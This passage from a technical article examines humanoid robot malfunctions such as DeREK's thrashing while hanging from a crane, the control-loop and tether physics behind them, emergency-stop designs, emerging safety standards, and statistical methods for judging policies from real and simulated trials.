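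New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* tentatively identifies the robot as an H1, a humanoid that is 1.80 m tall and weighs 47 kg. The location is also uncertain, since heise places the incident in an unidentified Chinese factory, while a YouTube channel cited by New Atlas places it at a public event.

The proposed causes are all speculation. heise thinks an error in the code was likely. The YouTube channel suggests that the robot lost its sense of balance because its tether was attached at the head. New Atlas adds that the engineers may have run a program that didn't work as expected. Unitree had not replied to New Atlas when the article appeared.

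Cix Liv, who runs REK, a San Francisco company that stages robot fights, posted the video of its robot, DeREK, on 19 July 2025. Futurism describes how DeREK flailed its arms and legs until the crane holding it collapsed. Liv can be heard asking his colleagues what they had run. He later explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", and said that DeREK could still walk.

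This is the operator's account, and nobody outside REK has confirmed it. A later Futurism article gives much the same explanation, but it draws on reporting by the journalist Ashlee Vance, who got the explanation from Liv. Futurism could not rule out a publicity stunt, and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the video.

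Reports also differ on which model of robot DeREK is. Futurism says it looks like a Unitree G1, while Ngo calls it an H1, as does Knutsson (2025) in *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears*. A G1 is about 45 cm shorter and 12 kg lighter than an H1, so the model would affect any estimate of how much harm the robot could have done.

### Why a hanging robot can thrash

When a standing robot leans forward, a balance policy turns the ankles so that the toes press into the floor. The floor pushes back, and the body returns towards upright. The sensors then show a smaller tilt, so the policy commands a smaller correction.

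When the robot is hanging, its toes have no ground to push against. The hips can still turn the torso back a little, but only by swinging the legs the other way, and when the legs stop, the torso swings forward again. The policy therefore keeps receiving a tilt reading that its corrections do not remove.

A simple model shows how the commands can grow. Let eₖ be the tilt before the k-th correction. The policy responds with a correction of size c·eₖ, and each unit of correction reduces the tilt by b. Then

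eₖ₊₁ = (1 − bc)eₖ.

Suppose c is 0.5. On the ground, with b equal to 1, a tilt of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. In the air, b may be close to zero, and the policy keeps commanding the same correction. But b can also be negative, because a hanging robot swings like a pendulum and a late correction can push the body in the direction it is already moving. If b is −0.4, the tilt grows by 20% with each correction and is about six times as large after ten. The corrections grow with it until the motors reach their limits.

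The policy's commands may grow even if the robot's tilt does not. Many policies, including those of Gao and colleagues, take their own recent commands as input. Such a policy can learn to push harder when its first push has little effect, which is sensible on the ground if a motor is weak. The legs also move more violently in the air, because torque that would have held up the body accelerates them instead.

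The policy may have no direct way of detecting that its feet are off the floor. Menlo's *teaching a humanoid to walk* describes a common arrangement in which a second network, the critic, evaluates the policy's actions during training. The critic receives the height of each foot and whether it touches the ground, while the policy receives only what the real robot's sensors can provide. Only the policy runs on the robot. It is unknown whether DeREK's policy worked this way.

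A robot hanging still from a head tether is held up by a force equal to its weight, just as a standing robot is, so the tether would not necessarily confuse its orientation sensor. The theory about the tether therefore needs a small correction, since the sensor could measure the tilt correctly while the policy's response to it failed.

This mechanism is probable but unconfirmed. Liv's explanation covers only the policy and the feet, and Dynamic Business suggested the feedback loop. The explanation fits the video of DeREK well. It also fits the May video, but several kinds of software error would fit it too.

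### An untrained condition, with no sign of an exploit

If Liv is right, DeREK thrashed because of a test condition absent from training. The May incident may have had the same cause, or it may have been a deployment fault. Neither case has been shown to be a simulator exploit, and a policy trained only on the ground earned no reward for anything it did in the air.

REK could test its explanation by running the same policy on a simulated robot hanging from a simulated rope. If the simulated robot thrashed too, the team would have seen the problem in simulation had they tested that condition. If it hung still, the engineers should check the deployment software and how the simulator models the rope and motors.

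One fix is to include hanging robots in training and reward the policy for keeping still. A simpler fix is a check in the deployment software that prevents a balance policy from starting until the legs are carrying weight, which the software can estimate from the motor currents. Blending in the policy's commands over several seconds, as Shehata did, would give an operator more time to react but would not remove the cause.

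### How a rope changes the test

A harness can distort a trial even when both feet stay on the floor. A 47 kg robot weighs 461 N. If the rope carries 30% of that, or 138 N, the feet press on the floor with only 323 N. The maximum friction force is the coefficient of friction, μ, times the force pressing the feet down, so it also falls by 30%. The table assumes that μ is 0.6.

| Share of weight on the rope | Force on the feet | Greatest friction | Hardest braking without slipping |
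|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (slack rope) | 461 N | 277 N | 5.9 m/s² |
| 30% | 323 N | 194 N | 4.1 m/s² |
| 60% | 184 N | 111 N | 2.4 m/s² |
| 100% (hanging) | 0 N | 0 N | none |

The last column falls because the rope supports some of the robot's weight without reducing its mass. The robot still needs the same force to speed up, stop or turn, but the floor can supply less of it. A robot may therefore slip under a loaded rope even if the same policy would have let it walk safely without one.

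A loaded rope also makes balancing much easier. Suppose it runs from a point on the robot at height a to a hook directly above, through a length L, with tension T. If the robot leans slightly, the rope pushes it back towards upright with a torque of

T·a·(a + L)/L

for each radian of lean. With the rope attached 1.5 m above the ankles and a hook 1 m higher, a tension of 138 N gives about 520 Nm per radian. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above its ankles, gravity tips it over with only 415 Nm per radian. The rope could therefore keep the robot upright with no help from its ankles, while carrying less than a third of its weight.

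A robot that stands with a rope holding up part of its weight may be unable to balance without it, and a robot that slips while supported this way may still have a good policy. The rope can therefore make a policy look better or worse than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

A slack rope avoids both problems until the robot falls. Then the robot drops through the slack, and the rope has to stop it. If a body of weight W falls freely through a distance s and stops over a further distance d, the average force on the rope is

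W(1 + s/d).

With 20 cm of slack and a stopping distance of 5 cm, that is about 2,300 N, or five times the robot's weight. A stretchier rope that stops the robot over 20 cm reduces the force to about 920 N, but the robot then needs 40 cm of clearance and may hit the floor first. (A robot whose knees buckle falls more slowly than this, so these forces are upper estimates.)

Even a well-chosen slack rope can leave a falling robot hanging with its feet off the ground while the policy is still running, and Liv blames this condition for DeREK's thrashing. The software should therefore stop the policy as soon as the rope catches the robot. A force sensor between the rope and the hook would help detect the catch, and it would also show which runs the robot completed without support.

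The frame needs to withstand sideways forces as well as the robot's weight. Suppose a 47 kg robot hangs from a 40 kg frame with its hook 2 m above the floor and its feet 0.5 m from the centre line. A steady sideways pull of about 210 N at the hook, less than half the robot's weight, is enough to tip the frame over. The dimensions of REK's crane are unpublished, but a wider base or bolts in the floor would make this kind of collapse less likely.

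### Later accidents during tests

Most reports of later incidents give less detail. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects news stories about an accident in China in December 2025. A G1 was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer, causing him pain. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries, and one attributes the kick to a delay in the robot's movements while another attributes it to an error in judging distance.

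A delay in copying a person's movements is a plausible hazard, even with a perfect policy. If the robot reproduces a kick half a second late, the person may already have stepped forward into its path.

In August 2026, several humanoids malfunctioned during preparations for two robotics events in Beijing. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* lists robots that crashed into barriers, broke at the waist or thrashed. The summary, which is also AI-generated, attributes the incidents to technical failures but doesn't establish what failed, so readers can't tell from it which were exploits, modelling errors or software faults.

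The next month, during a test in the Chinese city of Shaoxing, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, dates this to 7 September and reports that the operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. According to the article, the developers think the control system's feedback failed or a motion sensor was out of calibration.

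The developers' diagnosis deserves little weight because it is unclear who they were. iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), which appears to describe the same test, names Unitree as the maker. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) credits the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead.

### Protecting people near the robot

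According to New Atlas, the H1's joints can produce up to 360 Nm of torque. At the end of a 0.8 m limb, that is a force of 450 N, roughly the robot's weight, and a limb already moving fast can hit much harder. Hardware trials also damage robots, though a team can replace them. Two G1s broke while Gao and colleagues recorded motions.

The simplest protection is an exclusion zone that nobody enters while the motors have power. The zone has to allow for the robot's reach, its swing on the rope, and the frame falling over. The top of a 2.5 m frame can land 2.5 m from its base. But people often have to approach the robot to free a rope or steady it, and in the May video an engineer had to approach it while it was out of control. A winch and a power switch outside the zone would remove his two reasons for going near it.

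Engineers can also lower the limits on joint torque and speed for the first runs. This makes any blow weaker but can stop the policy from working. Shehata's G1 slowly collapsed when its ankles were too soft to hold a fixed pose. A robot that trips also needs to move a leg very quickly to catch itself. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American argues that the energy needed for this makes humanoids unsafe, and prefers a wheeled base with arms. Low limits make the most sense for a robot hanging in the air, because it doesn't need to balance.

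A tilt cut-off stops the policy when the body leans too far. It works well for a robot that is about to fall, but a robot hanging from its head or shoulders can thrash with its torso nearly upright. A limit on joint speed would be more likely to catch the thrashing, but it would also stop an intentional kick or jump, so engineers would have to set it separately for each motion.

A remote stop lets someone halt the robot from a distance, but only while they have the remote. In Shaoxing, the robot kicked the remote away. One solution is for the robot to stop whenever it loses contact with the remote or the operator releases a switch. A brief radio failure would then also stop the robot, which can be dangerous with a biped.

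### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

Cutting the power stops most factory machines safely, but it makes a standing biped fall. If the robot toppled like a rigid rod 1.8 m long, its top would hit the floor at √(3gL), or 7.3 m/s (26 km/h), where L is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A limp robot would fold up and land more slowly, but at 47 kg it can still injure someone underneath.

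A hanging robot can't fall as long as its frame holds, so cutting the power was a good response to the flailing H1. Doing the same could be hazardous if the robot were standing next to a person. The operator has to know whether the robot is hanging, or the software has to detect this with a force sensor on the rope.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the way its humanoid, Digit, stops. In the third generation, the robot's only dedicated safety function was a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. They later put a separate safety computer on board, which can step in when the main control software has a fault or makes a bad decision.

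They also added a category 1 stop. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) explains that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards, which gives the robot time to reach a stable position. The motors can still do harm during that time, so something has to control them properly, and a faulty policy that caused the emergency can't be trusted to do it.

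In the damping state that Shehata's software uses, the robot sinks to the floor more slowly than it would with no power, but nothing steers it away from people as it falls.

Another approach is to train the robot to fall well. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) describes a Disney Research project in which a simulated robot fell thousands of times and earned reward for landing with less impact. The researchers then tripped the real robot with a stick from several directions, and it showed no noticeable damage after a day of falls. However, the reward was for protecting the robot, not for avoiding bystanders. A policy trained this way could also learn to exploit errors in simulated impacts, so the researchers needed to test it on the real robot.

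Agility's newest model, Digit 5, can sit down before it is in danger of falling. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. Earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. Agility Robotics says it aims for the robot to share a space with people at a safe distance, which is a more limited goal than working in contact with them. According to the article, legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

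### Safety standards for balancing robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for machines that fall when they lose power. According to the proposal, existing standards were not enough. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

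The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was a committee draft in June 2026, and consultation on it had begun. Committee drafts normally go through further rounds of comment and voting, so there was not yet a finished standard for manufacturers to meet. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that started in January 2026.

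The draft applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels they have, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It covers their intended use and any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. After the videos of 2025, running a balance policy on a hanging robot would probably count as foreseeable.

But the draft excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and any robot outside an industrial environment. REK's fights, in which people steer the robots with headsets, would probably be excluded for both reasons, as would a dance on a public stage. It is less clear whether a research laboratory counts as an industrial environment. A planned second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

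ISO's revised service-robot standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was further along. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting approval, and it will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. The revision covers robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions under which they may touch people.

China is developing its own standards for humanoids. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards, including one that sets technical requirements for how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan, published in August, for at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety and test methods.

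*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Without waiting for those standards to catch up, laboratories can bolt down a frame, keep people out of reach, and check that a robot's feet are on the floor before starting a balance policy.

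## How many real trials a policy must pass

Shehata's fifth dance policy completed its routine in all three trials on a hard floor, but a policy that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing the same.

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

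p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A policy that fails more often than this would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

From about 20 trials on, the bound is close to 3/n. (Some authors use a two-sided interval, which gives a higher upper limit. For 20 clean trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the success rate at no less than 83.2%, which allows a failure rate of almost 17%.)

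Running 299 trials would take 30 hours at six minutes each, the pace of Kadian and colleagues' navigation runs. Most studies run far fewer. *PhAIL* (2026) lists the trial counts in 13 recent papers on real robots, several of which report only 10 to 25 trials per task and no confidence intervals.

A demanding test also rejects good policies. A policy that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. If the team plans 93 trials and allows one failure, a pass still shows a failure rate below 5%, and the same policy passes 76% of the time. For other combinations of trials and failures, *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) provides free software that calculates tight bounds from few trials.

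The acceptable failure rate depends on what happens when the robot fails. A rate of one in twenty may be tolerable if the robot drops a can, but not if it falls towards a bystander.

### Fifty-nine trials on one floor

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions are typical of those the robot will meet. Suppose a walking policy always falls on one floor in five and never falls on the others. If an engineer picks a floor at random and runs all 59 trials on it, the robot has an 80% chance of never falling. The engineer would then conclude that the policy fails less than 5% of the time, when its failure rate across floors is 20%. With one trial on each of 59 randomly chosen floors, the robot's chance of never falling would be about two in a million.

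The 59 repeats support a claim only about this robot on this floor, not about how the policy would do on a robot with more worn motors or a differently calibrated orientation sensor. *Physical AI* notes that trials may also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. An overheated motor, for example, could spoil several trials in a row.

What counts as one observation therefore depends on the claim. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, warns that treating the jobs in one run as independent would understate the uncertainty, because each job starts from whatever state the last one left. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, calls for 93 different objects to estimate success on unfamiliar objects to within ten percentage points, because more trials with the same few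 objects would not be enough.

### Passing by trying again

After a failure, engineers usually change something and run the robot again. Suppose they go through ten versions, none of them better than the first, and each succeeds half the time. The chance that at least one version passes three trials in a row is

1 − (1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Choosing the best of several policies by their results in real trials brings back the optimizer's curse, because the winner may have done well partly by luck. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) describes a correction for choosing among policies this way. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of policies. With ten policies, each would need 104 trials without a failure, instead of 59, to show a failure rate below 5%.

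That correction deals with luck, but a team can also overfit to its hardware test. If every version starts in the same pose on the same mat, the engineers will keep the changes that help on that mat. The tenth version may really succeed there almost every time and still fall in the next room, and more trials on the mat would not reveal the problem.

The remedy is a final test with new trials under conditions fixed in advance. The team stops changing the policy, its exported file and the robot's software. It decides which floors, starting poses and battery levels the claim should cover, draws the test conditions at random from that range, and writes down the number of trials and the criterion for success. Then it runs every planned trial and reports all the results.

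If the policy fails, the engineers can use the failures to improve it. They should test the next version under newly drawn conditions and report how many final tests they have run, since some version will pass by luck if they run enough tests.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers report the number of runs, starting conditions, success criteria and kinds of failure. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, its protocol also has the runs scored by someone who did not write the criteria.

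In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in simulation. They had an AI coding agent write control programs for tabletop tasks and improve them in a simulated copy of the scene. The agent looked for faults on 20 arrangements of the objects and kept a revision only if it did better on 20 others. The researchers tested the finished program once on 50 more arrangements, then ran it unchanged on real robots.

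Their work also shows how much the criterion matters. A program that knocked the carton flat scored 100% when the carton only had to end up on a box, but 0% when the carton also had to be upright.

### Stopping a test early

A fixed number of trials can be wasteful when one policy is obviously better than another. But if an engineer runs an ordinary significance test after every few trials and stops at the first significant result, false positives become more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Running extra trials after an inconclusive result also raises it.

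Sequential tests allow for these repeated checks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one for pass-or-fail results. The team running the trials chooses a limit on the total risk of a false positive and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, software calculates which tallies of successes justify stopping while keeping the risk within that limit.

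The researchers applied the test to records from a two-armed Franka robot folding a towel. Two versions of a policy had succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. The sequential test would have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed.

Small differences still take many trials to detect. Another robot put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials, but in 59% of 100 when distracting objects were present more often. The test was inconclusive. The researchers estimate that if those were the true rates, the team would have to allow for up to 500 trials in each condition.

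Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completes. Their test keeps a running total that starts at 1. After one trial of each policy, it becomes

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ · [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the two trials. The test declares the new policy better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such results in a row are enough.

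In records of 500 hardware trials across five tasks, stopping early would have saved 16% to 25% of the trials if they were scored pass-or-fail, and about 45% if they were scored with partial credit. Partial credit supports a weaker conclusion, though, because a policy can earn more of it without finishing the task more often.

A similar running total can test a single policy. To show that the policy fails less than 5% of the time, an engineer can multiply the total by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and stop when the total reaches 20. This takes 73 trials with no failures or 113 with one. Both numbers are higher than in the fixed tests, but the engineer can continue testing after a failure without invalidating the result.

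### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are much cheaper than real ones, but pooling 60 real trials with 2,000 simulated ones would give an average that comes almost entirely from the simulator, including its errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method that measures the simulator's error using a few paired trials, run both on hardware and in simulation, and then corrects the average of many simulated trials.

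Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a more general form of the estimator. With n paired trials and k extra simulated ones, the estimate of the policy's average real score is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − βfᵢ) + (β/k) Σf′ⱼ,

where Yᵢ and fᵢ are the real and simulated scores in pair i, f′ⱼ is the score in extra simulation j, and β is a weight. The second term is the simulated average, and the first corrects its bias. If the simulator adds 0.2 to every score, the 0.2 cancels out, so a constant error does no harm.

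Suppose first that simulation is unlimited. The second term then has no random error, and the variance of the estimate depends only on the differences Yᵢ − βfᵢ. If σ and s are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and r is the correlation between paired scores, each difference has the variance

σ² − 2βrσs + β²s².

This is smallest when β = rσ/s, which gives

Var(μ̂) = (σ²/n)(1 − r²).

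With n real trials alone, the variance of a policy's estimated mean performance is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single trial's result. Pairing each real trial with a simulated one and running many additional simulations multiplies that variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between paired real and simulated results. At r = 0.9 the factor is 0.19, so 19 real trials give the same precision as 100 without simulation. At r = 0.18 it is about 0.97, so the team still needs 97. With a limited number k of additional simulations, the factor is 1 − r²k/(k + n), so running only as many additional simulations as real trials halves the reduction in variance.

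This correlation is across episodes of one policy, whereas the sim-vs-real correlation for Habitat was across the average scores of nine agents. A simulator can rank several agents correctly without predicting which of one agent's runs will fail.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and had to do the same with other objects. For each object, the researchers averaged five real attempts and, separately, 100 simulated ones. The second policy, a version of the general-purpose model π₀, put objects in a box. Each estimate used 60 pairs of real and simulated results, plus up to 700 extra simulations for the first policy or about 2,100 for the second.

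| Test | Correlation, r | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

SureSim sets β to 1, so it can help only if the differences vary less than the real scores. In the last test, the differences varied twice as much. The policy's average real score in that test was 0.98 out of 1, which left little variation for the simulator to predict.

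The variances in the first two tests suggest savings of about 48% and 35%. The reported savings are smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples and any distribution of scores, which makes them wider.

Luo and colleagues reduced the number of real samples needed by much more with self-driving cars. Their simulator rebuilt scenes from recordings of real drives, and the simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995. Using 138 real samples, each paired with a simulation, and 781 extra simulations, they estimated the average as precisely as they would have with 807 real samples alone.

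Simulation helped far less with a four-legged robot. Researchers ran a simulation-trained policy on the robot 200 times, for two seconds each, and measured how closely it followed commanded velocities. The results had a correlation of only 0.07 with those from paired simulations, so 400 extra simulations barely reduced the number of real trials needed.

They then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculated that 145 pairs would then match 200 real runs. But training the model took another 50 pairs, bringing the total to 195, almost as many as the 200 real runs. Some of the higher correlation may also have come from the command alone, since some commands are harder than others.

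### How an exploit removes the saving

A policy that exploits its simulator can score well in every simulated episode, whether or not the matching real run succeeds. Simulated scores that hardly vary can't predict the real failures. For pass-or-fail results, if the real success rate a is lower than the simulated rate b, the correlation can be no higher than

r = √[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))].

A large gap between the success rates therefore limits how many real trials simulation can replace, whatever caused the gap. In the RESET study, a Unitree G1 succeeded in 13 of 40 real trials (33%) but in 84% of simulated trials on the same tasks. If the simulated rate was the same on the arrangements used for the real trials, r was at most about 0.30, and simulation could have replaced at most 9% of the real trials. The gap came from an ordinary modelling error, not an exploit. The real robot's balance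 controller shifts its body when the arms move, while the simulated robot's lower body was fixed.

On two other robots, Sun and colleagues recreated the starting arrangement of each real trial and ran the same program in simulation. The outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials on one robot and 90% of 80 on the other. But the first robot succeeded in 73 of its 80 real trials, so a simulator that always predicted success would have matched 91% of them. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes for that robot is between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on whether the real or the simulated run succeeded in each of the four mismatches. For the second robot, which failed more often, it is between 0.71 and 0.78, despite the lower agreement. To let others calculate this correlation, teams should report how often both runs succeeded, both failed, only the real one succeeded, and only the simulated one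 succeeded.

A high correlation measured on an old policy may not hold for a new one, because further training can introduce an exploit the old policy never used. Suppose r was 0.9 for the old policy, so the team plans 19 pairs for the new one, but an exploit has reduced r to 0.18. If the team keeps the old weight β and the scores vary as much as before, the estimate will have about 1.5 times the variance of one from 19 real trials alone. It will then be only as precise as an estimate from about 13 real trials, when the team expected the precision of 100.

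To detect this, the team has to run new paired trials and recalculate r and β, because r depends on real outcomes that more simulations can't provide. Nineteen pairs are enough to detect such a large drop, since a measured correlation of 0.18 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.59. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that distinguishing two correlations that differ by 0.1 takes about 457 pairs.

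Combining real and simulated trials is least useful when failures are rare. If every real trial succeeds, the real scores don't vary, so the team can't calculate r. Luo and colleagues also caution that their method estimates average performance, which can hide rare but dangerous failures. Unless a team assumes that its simulator predicts falls correctly, it still needs about 300 real trials without a fall to show that a humanoid falls in fewer than 1% of runs.
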